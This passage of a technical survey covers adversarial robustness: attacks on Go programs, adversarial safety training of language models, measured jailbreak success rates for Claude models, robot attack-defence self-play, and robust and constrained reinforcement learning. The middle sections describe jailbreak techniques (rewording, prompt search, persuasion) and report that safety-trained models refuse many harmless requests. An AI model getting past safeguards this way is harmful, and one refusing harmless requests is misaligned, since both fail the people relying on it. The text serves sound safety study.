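Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. Go programs on average play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the cyclic attack gives a defender a clear first target. They argue that if robustness is hard to achieve even in Go, it will probably be harder in messier settings.

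They also argue that a zero-sum game has no fundamental trade-off between average and worst-case performance. Image classification may have one, because giving up fragile features makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary images.

This argument doesn't hold for every zero-sum game, as the one-third policy in rock-paper-scissors shows. Go is different because both players see the whole board and take turns. From a winning position, a perfect player beats every opponent, so no policy can do better. A conflict remains only in lost positions, where a perfect player has no reason to prefer one losing move to another, but a player who sets traps would win more often against weak opponents.

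Real programs have limited networks and training time, though, and they did show a trade-off. After nine rounds, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Under the usual rating formula, that is a gap of about 115 points. According to KataGo's training site, doubling a network's speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points, so the loss is modest. Some of it may have occurred because Tseng and colleagues switched off some training features to keep the experiment simple.

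The Go experiments favored the attacker by letting it play as many practice games against a frozen copy of the victim as its compute allowed. The operator of a real system might notice thousands of strange games and restrict access or change the system. The results are therefore strong evidence that superhuman average play does not guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence about systems that can respond during an attack.

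### Language models that train against an attacker

A language model can also train against a learned opponent. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewords a request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers the reworded version. Both models learn at the same time, whereas the attackers and defenders in the Go experiments took turns.

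The closest earlier method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both roles in a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues keep the attacker and defender separate, because a model that writes good attacks on request is itself unsafe. They also reject the zero-sum game, because the attacker can win it by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about recognising harmful requests. In AdvGame, the attacker's goal is instead to make the defender confuse harmful requests with harmless ones.

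| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Offer safe, related information instead | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to hold back |

Another language model acts as the judge and picks the better of two responses, since language models compare responses more reliably than they score them individually.

Paulus and colleagues applied the method to two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows how often attacks produced a harmful answer. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed collections of attack prompts. PAIR, TAP and GCG search for prompts that work against the model being tested, and GCG also uses that model's weights.

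| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
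| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam, often by a wide margin, in all of these tests except DAN on Llama and GCG on Qwen. Its smaller advantage on GCG is unsurprising, because GCG's prompts contain unreadable strings and AdvGame's attacker trains only on readable text.

AdvGame hardly changed scores on a standard test of general knowledge, but it made the Llama model much less helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model gave a helpful response to 69.9% of these requests, down from 98.8%. Self-RedTeam had a similar effect on Llama (72.8%). The Qwen model's rate fell only from 100% to 94.4%. On another set of such requests, the Llama model trained with AdvGame was slightly more helpful than the original, so the effect on helpfulness depends on the test.

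To test how much of the protection came from having an attacker that learns, Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned only to write in the right format. The rate of harmful answers rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. A learning attacker therefore helped, but other choices mattered more. The three rates were 14.1%, 30.8% and 20.7% when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them. They were 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0% when the training examples came from the current models instead of a slowly updated average of recent versions.

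The test with AdvGame's own attacker was easier than the final tests in Go because the Qwen defender had trained alongside that attacker and could adapt to it. The attacker got harmful answers for 11.3% of requests. The Go defenders also did well against attackers from their own training, but they lost to attackers that kept training after the defenders had stopped. PAIR, TAP and GCG are a better test because they adapt to the finished model, but they work on one request at a time and don't learn a general strategy from many games against the same victim.

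### Red-team rates for successive Claude models

Robustness doesn't always improve from one release of a language model to the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made 15,652 automated attack attempts against each of three of Anthropic's Claude models. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

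The success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. These changes are partly explained by how often each model responded at all, because an empty response can't be harmful. The table separates attacks that search for a better prompt over several attempts from those that make a single persuasive request.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
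| All attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Search, only attempts with a response | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, only attempts with a response | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 looked much safer than Opus 4.8 against search, mainly because it left many prompts unanswered. Among answered prompts, the two models gave harmful answers at almost the same rate. Against persuasion, Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable than Fable 5 even among answered prompts, so refusals can't explain that difference.

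Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later than the other two models and with a newer attacker model, which may have raised Fable 5.1's rate. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how strict the judging is, with Opus 4.8 slightly worse if one or two of the five judges are enough. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every judging rule. The three models differ in many ways besides any training against attackers, so these rates can't show how well such training worked.

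### Attack and defence programs for robots

Attackers and defenders can also adapt to each other by rewriting software, without changing any network's weights. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend a simulated self-driving car, which had to follow a clear 60-metre route, and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk three metres. The attackers already had access to the robots' internal messages. After each of eight generations, both sides received the results and their opponents' code, then revised their own programs.

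The car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. In the third generation, the defending agent added a program that could take over the controls, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. One attacker then found a condition that switched this program off, and in the next generation the car crashed.

The humanoid did worse. It completed every walk when nobody attacked, with or without the defence running. The attack stopped it from reaching the goal in 30 of 40 trials without the defence. Benaharon and colleagues then ran each of these 30 attacks three times with the defence running, and the robot reached its goal in 11 of the 90 trials.

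Each robot had only one eight-generation run, on one simple task, so another run might go quite differently. In the scored trials, each defence faced only the attackers of its own generation. Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing new defences against past opponents as well, because a revision that stops the latest attack may allow an older one to work again.

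## Robustness to changes in how the environment behaves

A policy can also fail because its environment responds differently from the one it trained in, even when its observations are accurate and it has no opponent. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may slip on ice, and a worn motor may deliver less force than the policy commands. In a Markov decision process, these are changes in the transition probabilities.

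Designers rarely know an environment's transition probabilities exactly. They estimate them from records or build them into a simulator. Small errors can matter a lot because the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces each set of transition probabilities with a range of possibilities and judges a policy by the worst of them. Nilim and El Ghaoui worked out how to solve such problems, as did Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of probability distributions over next states that the designer considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. The best worst-case value of a state satisfies

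$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The robust Bellman equation for the best policy adds an inner minimum to the ordinary one, as if an adversary saw the chosen action and then picked the least favourable probabilities. A program can solve it by repeated passes over the states, as with the equation for false observations. Iyengar proves that some deterministic policy is optimal. For several kinds of sets of probabilities, solving the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than solving an ordinary MDP.

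For example, suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which pays 10 points but costs 50 if the robot slips, or a slow route, which always pays 5. If the robot slips with probability $p$, the fast route is worth

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p.$$

With $p = 0.05$, that is 7 points, so the fast route is better. If the probability may reach 0.2, the fast route's worst case is −2 and the robust choice is the slow route. The robust choice depends only on the highest possible slip probability, and it switches to the slow route when that probability passes 1/12 (about 8.3%).

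### Why the adversary chooses separately in each state

The robust Bellman equation is valid only if the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity, because when two probabilities vary independently within their own ranges, their possible pairs of values fill a rectangle. Under this assumption, the worst future from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so a program can compute one number per state and reuse it.

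Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two versions of rectangularity. The stricter version, sa-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose how the environment behaves separately for every state and action. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. For example, a robot might have one attempt to get through one of two doors, exactly one of which is locked. An s-rectangular set can express this, and a robot that picks a door at random gets through half the time. An sa-rectangular set lets the adversary lock both doors, so every policy fails. Algorithms for s-rectangular problems are still improving, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*,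 developed a single framework for solving a broad class of these problems.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that, without rectangularity, finding the best deterministic policy that responds only to the current state is NP-hard, even when the environment behaves in one of only two ways. This means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

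A six-step example shows the idea behind the proof. At each step the agent presses a left or a right button. In world 1, pressing left loses 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 points at steps one through six, and pressing right loses nothing. In world 2, the penalties for the two buttons are swapped. The policy's worst-case loss is therefore the larger of two sums, one over the steps where it presses left and one over the steps where it presses right. The best policy splits the penalties as evenly as possible, for instance by pressing left only at the first and fourth steps, which loses 5 points in either world. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a standard NP-hard problem.

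A rectangular version of this task is easy to solve, but the solution doesn't help in choosing a policy. The adversary can switch worlds at every step, so every policy has the same worst-case cost of 10.

Random policies and policies with memory can avoid the difficulty in this example. A robot that presses buttons at random receives an average penalty of 5 in either world. A robot with memory learns from the first step which world it is in and then always presses the button with no penalty, so its total penalty is at most 3. But the space needed to store a policy with memory can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Li also constructs a task with two possible worlds where improving a random policy in small steps can get stuck at a policy that is not the best. If the number of possible worlds can grow, finding the best random policy is NP-hard too.

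### The charge of over-caution

If the true slip probability is 0.05, the robust robot gives up 2 points on every trip. In larger tasks, caution can stop the policy from doing its task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a grid with one rewarded goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. When the set of possible transitions is fairly large, the robust solution avoids the path to the goal.

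Rectangularity can make this worse by combining bad conditions that never occur together. Suppose the fast route has two stretches of floor, and a cleaner waxes exactly one of them each night. The robot has a 6% chance of slipping on the waxed stretch and never slips on the other. The fast route is then worth 6.4 points, whichever stretch is waxed. A rectangular set allows both stretches to be waxed on the same day, which raises the chance of a slip to 11.6% and lowers the route's value to 3.0, so the robot takes the slow route unnecessarily. Iyengar acknowledged that rectangularity is not always appropriate.

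One remedy is to use coupled sets, which rule out such combinations. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* proposes a factor model, in which a few uncertain factors determine the transition probabilities in many states. However, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that rectangular sets are the only ones for which step-by-step calculation with a Bellman equation works in general. The calculation also works for the factor model when rewards don't depend on the next state. But a policy's worst case is then the same as under the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor model, so the coupling does not make the result any less cautious.

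Another remedy is to collect more data, which makes the set smaller. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds the set as a confidence region, which contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence level. If the delivery robot has slipped on 5 of 100 trips, a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The fast route's worst case is then 3.2 points, so the robot takes the slow route. After 50 slips in 1,000 trips, the interval shrinks to between about 3.7% and 6.5%, the worst case rises to 6.1 points, and the robot takes the fast route. The interval accounts for estimation error but not for later changes in the environment, such as a burst pipe that makes a dry floor slippery.

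A designer can also replace the worst case with a less extreme criterion. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst X% of outcomes, where the designer chooses X. Another option is to minimise the largest regret, as some methods for selecting training levels do.

| Criterion | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 6.1 | 5 | Fast |
| Average over the worst half of days | 5.2 | 5 | Fast |
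| Average over the worst fifth of days | 2.5 | 5 | Slow |
| Worst day | −2 | 5 | Slow |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 7 | 2 | Slow |

Minimising the largest regret and maximising the worst-case value favour the same route here, but they can favour different ones. If the slip probability can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the fast route's worst case is 4 points, so the worst-case rule still picks the slow route. Minimising the largest regret favours the fast route, because it is at most 1 point worse than the slow one, while the slow route can be 5 points worse than the fast one. Unlike these two rules, CVaR requires an estimate of how often each condition occurs.

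### A second agent that pushes

A simulated walking robot has too many states for a table of possible transitions, and it is impractical to list every way the real world might differ from the simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that many of these differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes motion.

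Their method, RARL, trains a second agent to apply such forces. Training alternates between the policy and this adversary, as ATLA later did for false observations. The adversary can push in places where the robot has no motors. It pushed the one-legged Hopper's foot, both feet of the two-legged walker, and the torso and feet of the cheetah.

The designer limits how strong the forces can be, and this limit controls how cautious the policy becomes. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary training. As the limit increases, training concentrates on worse and worse runs, much as CVaR does when its fraction is made smaller. Very large forces make learning unstable.

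Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each task from different random starting points. They compared these with policies trained with the same algorithm, TRPO, but without an adversary. They report that RARL policies performed significantly better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed after training, although the adversary had only applied forces. Even without any disturbance, RARL had a higher average reward on four tasks and about the same on the fifth, an easy balancing task. Part of RARL's advantage may therefore come from better learning in general rather than from resistance to a particular change. Limited forces also can't reproduce every difference between a simulator and a real robot, such as a delay between a command and the movement.

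Later work addressed problems with training the two agents against each other. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. It changes the adversary's objective to account for how much disturbance the adversary uses as well as how much damage it does. *LiRA* (2024) instead adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. In a 160-episode experiment (about 80 minutes) with a real walking robot, the method kept disturbances small during the first half of training, while it learned how the robot normally moves. The robot learned to respond to large disturbances by reducing its stiffness and walking in the direction of the push.

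A single adversary may also be too narrow a test. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a policy against a group of adversaries and updates only the most damaging ones. It then tests each finished policy by training new adversaries against it from ten starting points. Policies trained by RARL with one adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but policies trained by the herding method did better against the new adversaries. Updating every adversary in the group produced policies that did poorly even against the worst adversary in that group.

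### Actions that go wrong

Choosing where an adversary may push takes knowledge of the robot, and choosing a set of transition probabilities takes data. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, reduced the choice to a single number, $\alpha$, by having the adversary interfere with the policy's own actions. They defined two versions:

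- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$. This resembles an occasional sudden shove.
- In the noisy version, the robot always carries out a mixture, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$, of the policy's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, and it always has a deterministic optimal policy. The noisy version may require a randomized policy. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and can steer by any amount from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). It earns $x^2$ points, where $x$ is the amount it actually steers. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary can cancel any predictable choice by steering equally far the other way, so the robot goes straight ahead and earns nothing. If the robot flips a coin between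 hard left and hard right, and the adversary can't see the result, the robot earns at least 0.25 points on average.

Tessler and colleagues prove that alternating updates reach the optimal solution for the probabilistic version in small tasks, and they extend both versions to neural networks. They report that the resulting policies are robust to sudden disturbances and changes in mass, and that they perform better than ordinarily trained policies when nothing is disturbed.

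A later comparison contradicts that last result. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, developed a method that doesn't train a separate adversary. Like WocaR-RL, it learns worst-case values $Q_{adv}$ alongside the usual ones, but for altered actions instead of false observations. Their target is

$$r + \gamma \min_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} Q_{adv}(s', a' + \delta),$$

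where $\delta$ is a change to the next action. A gradient search finds the approximate minimum. Training then improves a weighted average of the ordinary and worst-case values. When the two call for conflicting changes to the policy, the method removes the conflicting part of each.

Nie and colleagues added this to TD3 and other algorithms. The table shows the normal score followed by the score under their strongest attack, which uses worst-case values learned separately for each policy. For the 2019 methods, each score is the better of the two versions' results.

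| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 → 719 | 3,953 → 740 | 3,155 → 621 | 9,745 → 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 → 2,130 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,887 → 778 | 11,167 → 2,902 |
| 2019 methods | 705 → 56 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 2,865 → 806 | 1,461 → 676 |
| TD3 with worst-case values | 6,228 → 2,853 | 4,725 → 1,172 | 3,618 → 914 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

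On Ant and HalfCheetah, the 2019 methods did far worse than plain TD3, with or without an attack. On Walker2d and Hopper, they did better than TD3 under attack but worse without one. These results come from another team's runs of the 2019 methods, which might have done better with different settings. Even so, a method designed for robustness can easily perform worse than ordinary training.

The 2025 method had the highest score in every column, but its advantage under the strongest attack was often small. On Walker2d it scored 1,172 against 1,064 for TD3 with random noise, and both figures had standard errors of more than 300. Random noise takes almost no effort to add, which makes it a hard baseline to beat. When Nie and colleagues added their method to PPO instead, the gain was clearer on Hopper, where it scored 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for plain PPO and 1,773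 for PPO with random noise.

### Averaging over simulators

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare a policy for real hardware, and it has no adversary. For each training episode, the simulator draws values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength at random from ranges chosen by the designer. The policy learns to do well on average over these draws. If $D$ is the distribution of simulators and $J(\pi, P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in simulator $P$, the difference from a robust MDP is

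$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\big[J(\pi, P)\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P).$$

If one day in ten is wet, domain randomisation would teach the delivery robot to take the fast route, which averages 6.1 points even though it loses 2 points per trip on wet days. Pinto and colleagues criticise averaging for this reason, and because it assumes that the designer knows how likely each condition is.

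Random draws may also miss dangerous combinations. If a robot falls only when six independent quantities are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, random draws produce that combination in one training episode in a million. An adversary that controls all six could produce it every time. Widening the ranges makes bad conditions more common but also makes the task harder everywhere, and too much randomisation can significantly reduce performance.

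### Selective attacks on a humanoid

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared domain randomisation with adversarial training by testing policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They trained the policies in simulation for two tasks: walking over uneven ground using a laser scanner, and imitating recorded human movements.

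Their attacker could alter the policy's observations, its commands and the motors' response. To make the comparison fair, they used the same kinds of disturbance, with the same limits, for the attacker and the domain randomisation. The attacker earned reward when the robot fell, tilted or wobbled.

Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker both to increase its own expected reward for destabilising the robot and to lower the policy's expected reward. They avoided the usual zero-sum game because earlier analyses had found that the attacker in such a game may not keep improving. If it stops, the policy overfits to a weak attacker and remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

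The attacker also received a penalty for every step on which it interfered. An attacker that interferes all the time can teach a policy to move timidly everywhere rather than to fix its weak points. With the penalty, the attacker learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to strike when the robot started to climb stairs. If the penalty was too small, the attacker wasted attacks on stable states, and if it was too large, the attacker interfered too rarely to teach the policy much.

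The table shows success rates in simulation for policies with three kinds of training.

| Disturbance in the test | No disturbance in training | Domain randomisation | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attacker | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation protected the policy well against random disturbances but not at all against a learned attacker with the same limits. The 95.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policy had trained against this kind of attacker. A new attacker trained against the finished policy might do better, as new attackers repeatedly did in Go.

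The tests on the real robot don't have this problem, because they included no attacks. Each policy made 20 attempts on each type of ground, including 30-degree slopes and stairs with 16 cm steps.

| Ground | Domain randomisation | Selective attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

On gravel, the difference is only four attempts out of 20, which could be due to chance. But over all five types of ground, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts with the policy trained against the attacker and in 64 of 100 with the other. In a separate test, the robot completed a 48-second dance with the adversarially trained policy but lost its balance after 26 seconds with the policy trained by domain randomisation.

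When disturbances were large, training with constant interference produced policies that did worse in an undisturbed simulator than those trained with domain randomisation. Policies trained against the selective attacker lost much less performance. This supports penalising interference, but the evidence for abandoning the zero-sum game is indirect, because none of the four kinds of training in the study used one.

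### When the reward is uncertain

The reward that a designer writes down may also differ from the one that matters in use. Reward-robust reinforcement learning treats this like uncertainty about transitions. It defines a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible rewards and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, \tilde r).$$

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such sets usually contain many rewards that rank policies identically. For example, if $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step leaves the ranking unchanged. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so every policy's return changes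 by the same amount. An adversary searching for the worst reward can waste many search steps moving between such equivalent rewards.

The remedy is to keep only one reward from each group of equivalent rewards. In a small grid task, an adversary restricted to these rewards wasted almost none of its steps, and the resulting policy had a substantially higher worst-case return.

Liu and colleagues prove that this reduction leaves the best worst-case return unchanged if $\Phi$ is zero in the starting state, which ensures that equivalent rewards also give each policy the same return. Without such a condition, the reduction can change which policy is best. Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions, each with a reward anywhere from 0 to 1. Every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If a program keeps only the difference between the rewards, by fixing the second action's reward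 at 0, the first action's reward ranges from −1 to 1. Always taking the second action then becomes the only robust policy.

For larger tasks, the method replaces the search for a worst reward with either a bonus for randomness (entropy) or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Earlier work showed that adding the entropy bonus to the return is equivalent to guarding against a particular set of rewards, and a similar result holds for the penalty. The method trains a network to estimate $\Phi$, removes the redundant part of the reward, and then runs PPO with the bonus or the penalty.

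This raised the average return on all eight tasks tested, including simulated robots, two Atari games and a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. With the entropy bonus, the score rose from 2,862 to 3,386 on Walker2d and from 4,240 to 5,085 on the pen task. Some baselines were weak, however. PPO with the entropy bonus scored only 1,387 on HalfCheetah, while ordinary PPO scored 7,117 in experiments by Sun and colleagues, although the set-ups differed.

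The improvement in robustness was also limited. In one test, Liu and colleagues altered the rewards during training so that walking backwards could also earn reward, then scored the policies on the original reward. With the largest alteration on Walker2d, PPO with the entropy bonus averaged −260 and the new method averaged −188. Both had scored roughly 3,000 when trained on the correct reward.

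## Safety limits during training

The defences described so far mostly protect a policy's return. A designer may also want to limit a particular harm, even if this lowers the return. The can-collecting robot from the first section earns 1.58 points per step if it always searches, but it is stranded about 83 times per 1,000 steps. If it goes home whenever its charge is low, it earns 1.33 points per step and is never stranded. Suppose the designer can accept 20 strandings per 1,000 steps.

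### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost, to an ordinary MDP. Altman set out its theory in a 1999 book. The aim is the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. The limits cover only harms that the designer included in a cost signal.

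If each stranding counts as 1 toward the limit and nothing else counts, the robot's best policy within the limit is, when its charge is low, to search 44% of the time and go home the rest. This earns 1.39 points per step and uses all 20 allowed strandings. For small tasks with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds such policies exactly.

A penalty in the reward can't reliably produce this policy. On low charge, the best policy switches straight from always searching to never searching when the penalty for a stranding passes 6, which is the original 3 plus an extra penalty $\lambda$ of 3. At exactly 6, every mixture of the two is equally good, so maximising the reward won't necessarily produce the mixture the designer wants.

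Larger tasks can be just as sensitive to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged "ant" for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the ant spent far too long outside the safe region, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Lagrangian training

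Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty weight during training. They repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost $J_C$.
2. Change the policy to increase $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$.
3. Update the weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

RaC uses the same kind of update, with the estimated loss under attack in place of the cost.

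Suppose the can-collecting robot switches to the best policy for the current $\lambda$ before each 1,000-step episode, with $\alpha = 0.01$. It starts by always searching, and each episode with 83 strandings raises $\lambda$ by 0.63. After five episodes, $\lambda$ passes 3 and the robot stops searching on low charge. Each episode without strandings then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.2, until it drops below 3 and the robot goes back to always searching. In the long run, the robot uses the always-search policy in about one episode in four. The average number of strandings over training meets the limit, but each episode's policy either exceeds the limit or is more cautious than the limit requires.

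A neural network changes more gradually, but the delay makes the cost overshoot the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost at five successive updates is 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25. The multiplier rises at each of the first four updates, so it is highest just as the cost reaches the limit. It keeps pushing the cost down, and starts to fall only once the cost is below 25.

The multiplier can also adjust too slowly when the policy learns something new. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the ant roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training, when its cost rose sharply. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit on two simpler tasks, but it could greatly reduce the return.

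One remedy uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which adds terms for the current excess cost and for how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty can ease before the cost reaches the limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) argue that many penalty methods are unstable near the limit because they do nothing until the policy crosses it. Their method, IP3O, adds a small bonus for staying below the limit. In the simplest setting, if $x$ is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is $x$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x - 1$ when it is negative. Being 0.5 below the limit earns a bonus of 0.39, and being 3 below earns 0.95. The bonus never exceeds 1, so the policy gains little from becoming much more cautious.

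### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to meet the limit after every update rather than only at the end. It needs to predict a new policy's cost before running it. For this it uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much more cost an action leads to than the current policy's average behaviour in that state. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the new policy $\pi$ that solves

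$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The averages use the states that $\pi_k$ visits and the actions that $\pi$ would take there. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that these predictions match the true return and cost in value and slope at the current policy, but become less accurate as the policy changes. The second constraint therefore limits the average KL divergence between the two policies, and the policies that satisfy it form the "trust region".

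In practice, CPO approximates the return and the cost as linear near the current policy and solves this simpler problem. It calculates a new multiplier for every update, so no excess builds up from earlier ones. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the update above satisfies

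$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This guarantee is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the policy may exceed the limit by 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, that is 140, although a policy that pays a cost of 1 at every step has a total discounted cost of only 100. Achiam and colleagues therefore also added a safety margin in most experiments, by counting the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state as part of the cost.

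In experiments with a simulated moving point, ant and simple humanoid, constrained policy optimization (CPO) always brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it.

### What an average limit permits

Even a policy that meets its limit exactly can do a lot of harm in some episodes, because the limit applies to expected cost. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode. A policy that costs 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half complies, although half its episodes use twice the budget. All three policies in this table comply:

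| Cost per episode | Average | Episodes over 25 | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 0 or 50, equally often | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 10 in 95% of episodes, 310 in 5% | 25 | 5% | 160 |

One alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which the last column shows for the worst 10% of episodes. A limit of 25 would reject the second and third policies. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with a trust region. However, CVaR is harder to estimate than the average. With 100 test episodes, an estimate for the worst 1% depends on a single episode.

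A designer can also require episodes to stay within the budget with probability 1, a requirement that only the first policy in the table would meet. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, imposes this requirement by adding the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs out.

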